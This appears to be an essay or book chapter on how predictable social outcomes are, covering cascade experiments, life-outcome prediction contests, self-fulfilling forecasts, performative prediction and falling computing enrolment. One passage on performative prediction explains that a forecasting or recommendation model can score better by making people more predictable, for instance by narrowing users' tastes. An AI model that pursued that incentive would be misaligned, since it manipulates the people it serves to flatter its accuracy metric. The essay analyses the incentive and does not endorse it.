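Suppose there are equal numbers of good and bad songs. Good songs get either 6 or 10 downloads, with equal chances, and bad songs get either 2 or 6. The overall average is 6, and the total variance is 8. Someone who can tell good songs from bad predicts 8 for the good ones and 4 for the bad, and is always off by 2, which leaves a variance of 4. F and R² are therefore both 0.5. Half of the variance is unpredictable even for someone who knows everything that can be known beforehand.

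R² has some drawbacks as a measure of predictability. It depends on how much outcomes vary in the group under study, and it is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes when some are much rarer than others. But the alternatives can be more misleading. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) evaluates one model on one set of tweets in many reasonable ways. Depending on the measure and on which tweets were included, a researcher could have called the predictions "extremely accurate" or reported that 60 per cent of the variance was unexplained. Very high accuracy is easy to get when success is rare. Fewer than 3 per cent of the chains of retweets in these data reached ten users, so someone who knows nothing about a tweet and always predicts "fewer than ten" will be right more than 97 per cent of the time.

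### What 852 million tweets could predict

Martin and colleagues chose to study Twitter because it offered more data than almost any other social system. They collected the tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites, 852 million tweets by about 51 million users, and tracked the retweets until the end of March. They tried to predict how many retweets each tweet would get, using only information available before it was posted. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

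Information about the content was almost useless. The topic, the website and the time of posting gave an R² close to zero, and adding a link's past success still left it below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past average number of retweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete information. Further information hardly helped, and that average alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

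That plateau suggests that most of the remaining variance is luck, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers may have lacked the right information, as they admit. So they also simulated a network of 7 million users, where they could know everything. Content spreads through this network like an infection, and the quality of a piece of content is the average number of further people each sharer infects. They ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality, or 8 billion in all. The repetitions show how much the outcome varies when the starting user and the quality are the same.

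When all content had the same quality, at a level that matched the real Twitter, a perfect forecaster reached an R² of about 0.93, because knowing which user had started each cascade accounted for nearly all the differences in size. When quality averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15 per cent between pieces of content, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the quality of each piece exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because better content produces larger cascades, whose sizes are also much more erratic.

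Errors in the forecaster's knowledge similarly reduced predictive accuracy. With an average quality of 0.3 and no real variation between pieces, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in her estimate of quality grew from 20 to 30 per cent. The simulated forecaster has an advantage over any real one, because nobody estimates the appeal of a joke or a news story to within 20 per cent before publishing it.

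Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, found something similar in a model with thresholds like Granovetter's. Information available beforehand explained 32 per cent of the variance in cascade size (on a transformed scale) in random networks and 46 per cent in networks with a few very well connected members. They called this considerable explanatory power, while Martin and colleagues treat a comparable figure as a sign that prediction is limited. Both descriptions are fair, because an R² of 0.4 is very useful to someone who places many small bets but not to someone who has to get one case right.

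Martin and colleagues say the limits for other complex social systems are probably even lower, since researchers usually have less data about them. That seems too general, because retweets depend especially heavily on luck and some behaviour is far more regular. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who were in their most visited location 70 per cent of the time in any given hour, so guessing that someone is in their usual place works quite well. They also say that, apart from special cases like this one, nobody has worked out how to find the theoretical limit for a given social system.

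### Why it helps to wait

Many studies report much better predictions of online success than these. Most of them let the forecaster watch the process for a while before forecasting, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". Film studios do the same when they estimate a film's total earnings from its opening weekend.

Peeking at early results works for the same reason that the early stages are hard to predict. When success breeds success, an early lead tends to last, whatever caused it. In Arthur's market, nobody can name the winner before the first sale, but anyone can once A is 21 buyers ahead. The forecaster can do this without learning anything about A's quality, because the luck that decides the outcome has already happened.

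An *ex-ante forecast* is made before the process starts and is based on a thing's properties, whereas a forecast that uses peeking is based on its success so far. The second kind is useful to a film distributor who can still change the number of cinemas, but it doesn't help someone decide which film to make. A company deciding whether to release a new technology is in the film maker's position. A regulator who watches the first months after the release is closer to the distributor, but under increasing returns the outcome may become hard to change just as it becomes clear.

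### Predicting the course of a life

Songs and tweets become popular partly because people copy one another. Many important outcomes in a person's life, such as losing a home or doing well at school, depend less directly on imitation, so they might be easier to predict. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this in 2017 with data from a long-running study of several thousand American children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, an unusually large share of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen. The organisers gave competitors the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen.

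The organisers received 160 submissions, which ranged from conventional statistics to elaborate machine learning. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. The best submissions did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables that an expert had chosen.

Researchers disagreed about the reason. According to *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), some thought theories of child development were incomplete or wrong, some thought a few thousand families were too few for machine learning, and some thought such outcomes can't be predicted at all. The six outcomes might also have happened to be hard to predict. Two large studies from autumn 2026 help narrow down the explanations.

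Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes instead of six, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more so than others. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. So the Challenge's poor results were not due to its choice of six outcomes. All of this rests on one survey, and the results so far come from half of the families, because Cantrell and colleagues are keeping the other half for a final check.

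The second study had far more data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a detailed survey of about 1,400 people. Others used government registers of the whole population, including about 6 million people in this age group, which record income, housing, family and social networks.

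Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the births without raising many false alarms. F1 is not comparable with R². The best model with survey data scored 0.76 and the best with register data scored 0.59. The gap was partly because births were more common in the survey sample, but when both models made predictions for the same people, the register model, which used millions of records, still did no better. Two newer methods each scored 0.57, slightly less than an older method based on decision trees. One was a model with the same type of architecture as a chatbot, trained on life histories, and the other was a language model adapted to the task. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people made hardly any difference.

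Unlike the registers, the survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple formula using only their answers scored 0.64. Knowing people's plans seems to matter more here than the number of people in the data or the sophistication of the model.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on how well models can predict births. Luck affects how soon couples who are trying for a child conceive, whether a pregnancy fails, and whether contraception fails. In a simulated population where only age, partnership, intentions and this biological luck mattered, the best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births came from failed contraception. Real models score well below that. Better information might close the gap, but part of the gap might also be due to luck that the simulation leaves out, such as meeting a partner or losing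 a job. The ceiling is therefore more likely too high than too low.

These studies count against the idea that more of the same data, or a newer model, will soon make lives predictable, but they don't rule out that a different kind of data will. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they had written, about as well as or better than genetic data or expert assessments. Essays may contain information that surveys don't collect. But ability and education are among the more stable facts about a person, and essays are probably less informative about who will be laid off in a particular year.

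### From songs and tweets to the effects of a technology

These results come from studies of songs and tweets, so they apply to machine learning's effects only where the process is similar. The average outcome for a certain kind of case can also be much easier to predict than a single outcome. An earlier Twitter model that Martin and colleagues discuss explained only about 34 per cent of the variance in the size of individual cascades, or how far each tweet spread. When its makers grouped cascades and compared the average prediction with the average outcome, R² was about 0.98. Life insurers similarly rely on predicting death rates across groups, not when each customer will die.

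The Music Lab figures show a similar contrast, though the researchers don't emphasize it. Imitation made a large difference to which songs people downloaded but very little to how many. In the first run, people who saw the download counts downloaded 1.2 songs each on average, and people who didn't downloaded 1.1. In the second run, the figures were 1.4 and 1.5. A record shop that only wanted to know its total sales could have largely ignored imitation.

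Some effects of machine learning are totals of this kind. If a hospital reads scans with a model that misses one tumour in fifty, it can estimate how many tumours the model will miss, though nobody can say which patients will be affected. The estimate is good because there are many patients and one patient's result has little influence on another's. A developer can also learn about such effects from a trial with a few thousand cases.

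Other effects happen only once for a whole society, so a forecaster can't average over many cases. Which company's assistant becomes the standard in schools is one such effect, more like the choice of railway gauge than the number of missed tumours. Steinhardt's example of writing assistants that favour one style is another. A forecaster might reasonably expect written English to become more uniform without knowing which style will win. Not knowing the winner matters little if all the possible winners are about equally good, but it matters a lot if one of them would do serious harm.

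A sample average can also be misleading when a few cases make up most of the total. Most tweets get no retweets and a few get enormous numbers, so a sample that misses the most retweeted ones will greatly underestimate the average. Harms may well be distributed in the same way, with many small incidents and an occasional very large one. If so, a first year without a very large incident is weak evidence that the average harm is low.

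History happens only once, but researchers can run the same population of AI systems many times, which may let forecasters get around that problem when the participants are AI systems. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) did this with groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and had no information about the group as a whole, yet the whole group came to use the same name.

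Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them, whereas Arthur's island suggests that the winner would be a matter of luck. The preference came from the interaction, since agents reacted to early successes and failures in ways that slightly favoured certain names, and repetition magnified this. A minority of agents who stubbornly used a different name could also sometimes bring the rest over to it, once the minority was large enough.

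Forecasters could not have predicted the winning name by testing agents one at a time, but they could have predicted it fairly well by running the whole group repeatedly. Researchers who study only single systems could easily mistake an outcome that is hard to infer from individual agents for one that is purely random. Repeated runs probably wouldn't help as much with human society, because people differ from one another far more than these agents did, remember more than a few rounds, and can't be reset for another run.

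To forecast an effect of machine learning, a forecaster can first ask whether one person's use makes the next person's use more or less attractive. If it becomes less attractive, as with a crowded road, chance events tend to cancel out and past data should be a decent guide. If it becomes more attractive, she should expect one option to dominate but not be confident about which one. Many cases are mixed. A chatbot may improve as its maker learns from more users, which favours the leader, but a person who writes letters with it gains little from her neighbour using the same one, and she can switch in an afternoon. The railway companies could not switch that quickly, because they would have had to replace their tracks and trains together.

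## How forecasts and predictive models change what they predict

Unlike the weather, people can respond to a forecast about them, and their response becomes part of what the forecaster was trying to predict. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His fictional Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank becomes insolvent because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

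Merton defined a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as an initially false prediction that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people heard it. For example, drivers who hear that a bridge will be jammed may avoid it, which keeps it clear.

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are hard to recognise afterwards, because a forecast that caused its own success looks just like a good forecast and a warning that worked looks like a false alarm. Merton describes white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of most jobs, many Black workers took the ones that strikes had opened up, which the unionists saw as proof that they had been right. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first is that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared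 in industries where the unions had let Black workers in, but usually there is no such comparison.

### A false ranking that mostly came true

One way around this is to spread a claim known to be false and see what happens. Salganik and Watts (2008) did so in *Leading the Herd Astray*, using their online music market. The 2006 experiment there had shown visitors the true download counts. The later experiment, with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs looked like hits.

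For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the false ranking didn't hold for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. The link between a song's appeal and its success weakened, and people downloaded fewer songs in total. Salganik and Watts call their results "partial and speculative".

An analysis of the earlier Music Lab data suggests why the best songs recovered. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) split each visitor's behaviour into two steps, choosing a song to sample and deciding whether to download it. Other people's choices affected only the first step. A false count can therefore get a dull song many listeners without making them like it, while most of the few who try a very good song will download it. The drop in total downloads also fits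 this explanation, since visitors were probably spending their time on songs they didn't want.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a trial on a live discussion site in which Muchnik and colleagues gave a random false upvote or downvote to some of more than 100,000 new comments. Comments with a false upvote later received more upvotes than untouched ones. Comments with a false downvote received more downvotes but even more upvotes, so their final scores were about what they would have been anyway.

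Music listeners can check a false claim about a song in three minutes, and they gain nothing by downloading a bad song because other people did. A bank depositor, by contrast, should withdraw her money if she expects the others to withdraw theirs, even if she knows the bank is sound. Forecasts about technology can resemble either case. If a newspaper wrongly predicts that people will love a certain chatbot, they can try it and find out. If the newspaper predicts that one company's software will become the standard in schools, a head teacher who disagrees may still buy it to avoid having software that no other school uses.

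### The Lucas critique

People's expectations can also make a prediction wrong even if nobody has published it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for comparing policies with statistical economic models based on how people had behaved under earlier ones. He pointed out that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

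The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In much past data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, possibly because firms mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products and hired more people. An official who saw this pattern might try to create jobs by letting prices rise. But if inflation runs at 5 per cent year after year, workers come to expect it and ask for 5 per cent more pay. Firms learn that their costs will rise as fast as their prices, so they stop hiring extra people, and inflation stays high without creating jobs.

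Using a machine-learning model can also make it less accurate. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants higher if they rarely move house, because such people tend to repay their loans. Once applicants hear of this, some of them give their parents' address, and a stable address becomes a worse sign of who will repay. The model's predictions are then less accurate than they were when the lender tested it.

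Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and constraints, which change less than their behaviour does. That helps only if the economist gets the goals right. His critique is consistent with some measured relations lasting, as the link between new motorway lanes and extra driving did for decades. A relation that has survived several changes of policy is a safer guide than one measured under a single policy.

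### Why some public forecasts can still be right

A public forecast of people's behaviour can be correct even if people respond to it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, proved that there is a number the forecaster can announce that will still be right after people have heard it, if their response is continuous. Continuous means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

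Suppose commuters can cross a river by bridge or tunnel, and every evening a radio station forecasts the share *p* who will take the bridge the next day. The higher the forecast, the more people choose the tunnel, and the share who actually take the bridge is 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the station forecasts 60 per cent, only 30 per cent take the bridge. A forecast of 40 per cent is correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

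If an outcome between 0 and 1 changes without jumps as its forecast moves from 0 to 1, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it leads to. This is because the outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at one of those ends or somewhere between them. Mathematicians call that value a *fixed point*, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several linked forecasts.

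A jump in how people respond to a forecast can leave the forecaster with no correct answer. Suppose the station calls the bridge "busy" whenever it forecasts that 50 per cent or more of commuters will take it, and commuters listen only for that word. If they hear it, 30 per cent take the bridge, and if they don't, 70 per cent do. Every forecast of 50 per cent or more is then too high, and every lower one is too low. Every real response has some jumps, because the number of people crossing can only change by whole people, but with 100,000 commuters a jump of one person is too small to matter.

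Forecasts can move voters in two opposite directions. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, distinguish a bandwagon effect, where voters move towards the party leading in the polls, from an underdog effect, where they move towards the one trailing. A pollster who knew the size of both effects could in principle adjust the forecast for them. There may also be more than one correct forecast. If depositors believe whatever a famous analyst says about their bank, her forecast will come true whether she predicts failure or survival, so her choice of forecast determines what happens.

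Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that the 1954 result is fragile in a model of a whole economy with uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may not find it. In the first example, a station that uses the latest result as its next forecast quickly approaches the correct one. If it starts by forecasting 60 per cent, 30 per cent take the bridge. Its next forecasts are 30, 45 and 37.5, and the error halves each time. If commuters react more strongly, so that the share on the bridge is 0.9 − 1.5*p*, or zero when that is negative, the correct forecast is 36 per cent. But a station that starts at 40 per cent sees 30 per cent take the bridge. It then forecasts 30 and sees 45, forecasts 45 and sees 22.5, and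 within two weeks its forecasts are swinging between zero and 90 per cent.

The station could fix this by revising its forecasts less each time. If each new forecast is halfway between the last forecast and the last result, the forecasts run 40, 35, 36.25, 35.9, and settle at 36. So whether forecasts settle depends on both how much the forecaster revises them and how strongly people respond.

### Performative prediction

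A company that retrains its model every month on the latest data is in much the same position as the radio station. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a general theory of this situation. A prediction is *performative* if people or institutions act on it in ways that change the outcome it predicts.

The theory uses four symbols. θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, which for the radio station are the number it announces. *z* stands for a single case, here one commuter, recorded as 1 if she takes the bridge and 0 if she takes the tunnel. The *loss* ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that case, for example by the squared difference between the forecast and her choice. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once a model with settings θ is in use.

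The *performative risk* is the average loss on the cases that the model itself helps to produce:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, D is fixed, and the developer looks for the θ that fits it best. Here θ appears twice, so changing the model also changes the data it has to fit.

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces, so retraining gives its owner no reason to change it. In the first bridge example, a forecast of 0.4 is stable. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model may not be optimal. When the station announces 0.4, its average squared error is 0.24. When it announces 0.425, 38.75 per cent of commuters take the bridge, so the forecast is slightly too high, yet the average squared error falls to about 0.2388. The error falls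 because a more uneven split between bridge and tunnel makes each commuter's choice a little easier to predict.

The gain in this example is tiny, but it shows that a forecaster can get a better score by making people more predictable. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why. A scoring rule is "proper" if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the forecaster also has an incentive to make the outcome easier to predict, which the rule doesn't account for. A recommendation system could likewise improve its accuracy by narrowing its users' tastes, without anyone intending it.

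Perdomo and colleagues then asked when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. The answer depends on three more quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the *sensitivity* of the population, or the most that the distribution of cases can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- γ (gamma) says how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, the data clearly favour one model over its neighbours.
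- β (beta) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit.

If the loss has this curvature and smoothness, retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. The forecasts settle in the first bridge example, where ε is 0.5, but swing ever more widely in the second, where it is 1.5. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that if any of the assumptions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge, though it may still do so by luck.

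Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie near each other under certain conditions. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any possible model whenever ε is above γ/(2β). When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore leads steadily to that model. The case is artificial, but it means that a developer can't assume her model is good because it has stopped changing.

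Later papers have tried to bring the theory closer to real systems. The original result assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this assumption by modelling people as responding to the model's predictions instead of its internal settings. This is also more realistic, since loan applicants react to a refusal, not to the network's settings. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory to cases where the decision maker sees only some of the outcomes. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

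Thresholds are a harder problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that decision makers often act only when a prediction passes a cut-off, as when a bank lends to everyone who scores above 600. A tiny change in the model can then move many people across the cut-off, and there may be no stable model, for the same reason that the word "busy" left the radio station without a correct forecast.

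According to the theory, a developer needs to measure how strongly people respond to the model, but data from before the launch can't contain that response. She can estimate it by, for example, releasing different versions to different towns, but this misses any response that spreads between towns.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have measured the loop in house prices. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimated price for most homes. If sellers use the estimate to set their asking price, and Zillow uses asking prices to update its estimates, an error could reinforce itself. Runshan Fu, Ginger Jin and Meng Liu tested this in a 2022 working paper by studying times when Zillow changed its formula, which moved the estimates for reasons unrelated to the homes. Asking and sale prices followed the estimates, and the estimates quickly followed new listings and sales.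 But each step passed on only part of the previous change, so errors faded away in their simulations, as in the bridge example where the error halves every day.

There is good evidence that what a recommendation system displays changes what people choose. The trials with false counts and false votes showed this effect, and Krumme and colleagues found that a song's position on the page mattered too. A system that learns from clicks will therefore partly learn from its own earlier choices. These findings don't establish how much this feedback affects choices over several years, because a trial that changes one vote or one list provides little evidence about what happens when the system keeps retraining on the results.

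Predictive policing could preserve or amplify errors in crime records, because police mostly record crime where they look for it. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. If a police force divides its patrols in proportion to the records, about 60 per cent of new records will come from the first district, and the original error will persist. If it sends every patrol to the district with more records, that district will soon account for all new records.

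In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and found that its predictions could reinforce themselves. The algorithm repeatedly selected areas where police had already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. When the researchers added extra recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers, it predicted a higher risk of crime in those same areas. This was a simulation, and no police force had acted on the results.

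A field trial in Los Angeles gave less cause for concern. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when an algorithm chose where officers should patrol with days when human analysts chose, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the three had helped found a company that sold such software. The comparison would also miss any bias that the analysts shared with the algorithm. The trial shows that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, at least over the months it lasted, but not that the loop is harmless.

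### Falling enrolment in computing

In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at American four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment barely changed, and enrolment in health subjects grew. The decline had started a year earlier, when four-year colleges lost 8.1 per cent of their computing undergraduates, as The Next Web reported in *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*.

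By the time the number of computer science majors fell, students had heard many forecasts that AI would take over programming. If these forecasts put them off, a prediction about machine learning has had a large social effect, whether or not it turns out to be right. Some department heads think this is part of the explanation for the decline. Mehran Sahami, who chairs computer science at Stanford, told MarketWatch (2026) that the causes included the perception that AI would write more of the code and large layoffs at technology companies. His counterpart at Princeton complained that the perception "doesn't quite match reality" (Opperman, 2025, *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*).

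Surveys give mixed support. In a poll that Axios reported in *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 16 per cent of students said they had changed their main subject because of AI's possible impact, as did 25 per cent of those in technology subjects. These figures don't show which way the students moved, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag note in *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* that a Lumina Foundation-Gallup poll with the same 16 per cent figure did not cover this. In an earlier survey of high-school students, *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 11 per cent said generative AI had encouraged them to study computing and 10 per cent said it had put them off, but only 80 students answered.

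Eckhardt and Goldschlag also looked at the subjects whose graduates usually go into jobs with many tasks that AI can do. Enrolment in the most exposed group was 8 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other subjects more than made up for the fall in computing. So as of 2025 students weren't avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general, though they may have been avoiding programming, the job that the best-known forecasts were about.

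There are several other explanations for the decline. Jacob Light, a Stanford economist whose data cover more than 50 million course sections, lists five possible causes, including a weak job market for junior developers, poorer preparation in maths and the rise of data science as a separate subject. The Next Web reports that his data can't separate their effects and that he doesn't claim AI caused the decline.

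Berkeley itself cut computer science places by lowering its admission targets and restricting access to advanced courses. California Magazine's *Major Issue* reports that the department expects the number of graduates to fall from 1,029 in 2025 to around 350 in 2027. Applications to Berkeley's computing programmes rose by nearly 25 per cent between 2020 and 2025, despite a slight dip in the last two years. Students may also be moving to related subjects. San Diego was the only University of California campus where the number of computer science majors did not fall in 2025, and the only one to have launched an AI major, according to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*.

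Immigration policy matters most for graduate courses. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26 per cent in 2025, and lists visa problems as one likely cause. But visas can't explain much of the fall at two-year colleges, which have few foreign students. Most of those colleges also don't ration places as Berkeley does. Some students are also leaving after they have started. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0 per cent of computer science bachelor's students who entered in autumn 2024 were still studying a year later, the lowest figure among the ten biggest fields.

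This suggests that students' expectations about jobs probably explain a good part of the undergraduate decline. It is far less clear how much those expectations come from forecasts about AI rather than from graduates who already can't find work.

The decline in enrolment may affect whether the forecasts come true. Aaron Reed, who runs a Utah college that once renamed itself after computer science, told MarketWatch (*Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments*, 2026) that falling enrolment and renewed demand could create a shortage of graduates and more openings for them. The forecast of too few jobs would then be self-defeating. It could also be partly self-fulfilling if employers who can't find junior programmers buy more AI instead.

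The delay between choosing a subject and graduating makes it easy for students to overshoot. Departments in the Computing Research Association's survey awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2025, while new bachelor's enrolments fell by 12.9 per cent. Most of those graduates had chosen the subject during the boom of the early 2020s. Students who now avoid it because of today's job market are using that market to predict the one they will enter in about 2030, and if most of them reason the same way, they may overshoot in the other direction.

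Two experiments may soon show how much forecasts affect career choices. Chuan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to give a random group of undergraduates information about how generative AI has changed occupations, and to track their course choices and later jobs through official records. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* randomly varies what people read about AI's possible effects on the job market, and measures how their preferences change. Both groups in each experiment face the same job market, so any difference between them would have to come from what they were told.

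## New knowledge, new uses, and which patterns remain predictable

Students choosing a degree now are partly guessing what AI will be able to do in 2030, and that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this kind of ignorance makes history impossible to predict. His target was *historicism*, his name for the view that history follows laws from which a scholar can work out its later stages. In the 1930s he had criticised it as a method that bore no fruit. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he went further and said he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the core of his argument:

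1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since vaccines and nuclear weapons changed history. Popper defended the second by arguing that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could have predicted the content of general relativity in 1900 would have had the theory 15 years before Einstein. Popper applied this argument to machines too, because a computer can't work out its future results before it reaches them. A powerful AI system might predict human scientists' discoveries by making them first, but it couldn't predict its own next discovery that way.

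This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but much less so about their rate, cost or broad direction. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so a company with fifty in trials can expect about five approvals without knowing which drugs will succeed. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists saw within months that a bomb might be possible, though the engineering was still unknown and would take years.

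The two premises are also not enough for the conclusion, because new knowledge makes a forecast wrong only if it affects the thing being forecast, and does so in time. No discovery will change how many people turn sixty next year. New techniques also spread slowly, so much of what will change society in the next five years probably already exists in some laboratory or small firm. Popper accepted conditional forecasts, such as an economist's claim that a shortage will follow if a government caps prices. Some defenders of Marx rely on these limits of the argument and reply, as Mises Wire notes, that he described tendencies, not inevitable events.

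### Uses that nobody planned

A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, is one that many industries can use and that prompts them to make further inventions. It makes Popper's problem worse because a forecaster has to guess what millions of users will think of doing with it, as well as what scientists will discover.

The planners of the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, wanted researchers at one site to be able to use computers at another. The historian Janet Abbate recounts in *Inventing the Internet* (1999) that Lawrence Roberts, who led the project, had dismissed sending messages as an unimportant reason to build it. In 1971 the engineer Ray Tomlinson, without being asked, adapted two existing programs to send messages between machines. Within two years, email made up about three quarters of the network's traffic. The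 planners could perhaps have predicted this, because people who shared a computer had been leaving each other messages on it since the 1960s.

Something similar happened with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on ordinary text and opened to selected users in 2020. That summer, the developer Sharif Shameem showed that it could turn a plain English description of a web page into working code. A year later, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 could produce simple programs although nobody had trained it specifically for that. They then built a model for writing code, and coding assistants became one of the main uses of language models. By autumn 2026, enrolment in computing was falling, probably partly because of these assistants. Someone assessing GPT-3 in early 2020 as a tool for writing text would have had little reason to consider its effect on enrolment in computing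 degrees.

In both cases, the developers could have predicted that users would find important unplanned uses, but they would have struggled to name those uses.

### Predicting the kind of thing that will happen

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that predictions of this general sort are often the best that social science can offer. He made the argument in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, a 1964 essay for a book in Popper's honour, and returned to it in his Nobel lecture. A *pattern prediction* gives only the kind or range of outcomes to expect, whereas a *point prediction* names a particular outcome, such as the price of bread next March.

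*The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974) uses the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all this, so the score is unpredictable. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played and know what kinds of move to expect.

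Hayek thought averages don't solve the problem because a market depends on how its members are connected as well as on what they are like. A death rate is enough for a life insurer, but an economist who wants to know the exact price at which every willing seller can find a buyer would need facts scattered among millions of people.

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions must be open to refutation. "AI will transform work" is not, because almost anything that happens could count as transformation. A refutable prediction would be "Within two years, most use of this model will be for tasks its developer did not list." Hayek also warned that officials who act as if they have knowledge they lack will do harm. The same warning applies to a company that claims to know what benefits its product will bring.

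He thought economists were wrong to look for numerical constants. He was too pessimistic about this, at least for the cost of manufactured goods.

### How costs fall

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. *Wright's law* generalises this:

C = C₀ × (X ÷ X₀)^(−w)

An experience curve gives the cost per unit as C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−w), where C₀ is the cost when manufacturers have made X₀ units in total, C is the cost once they have made X, and w sets how fast the cost falls. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated w at 0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of the total therefore cuts the cost by about 23 per cent, since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77. If panels cost $1 per watt today, they will cost 77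 cents after one doubling, 59 cents after two and 45 cents after three.

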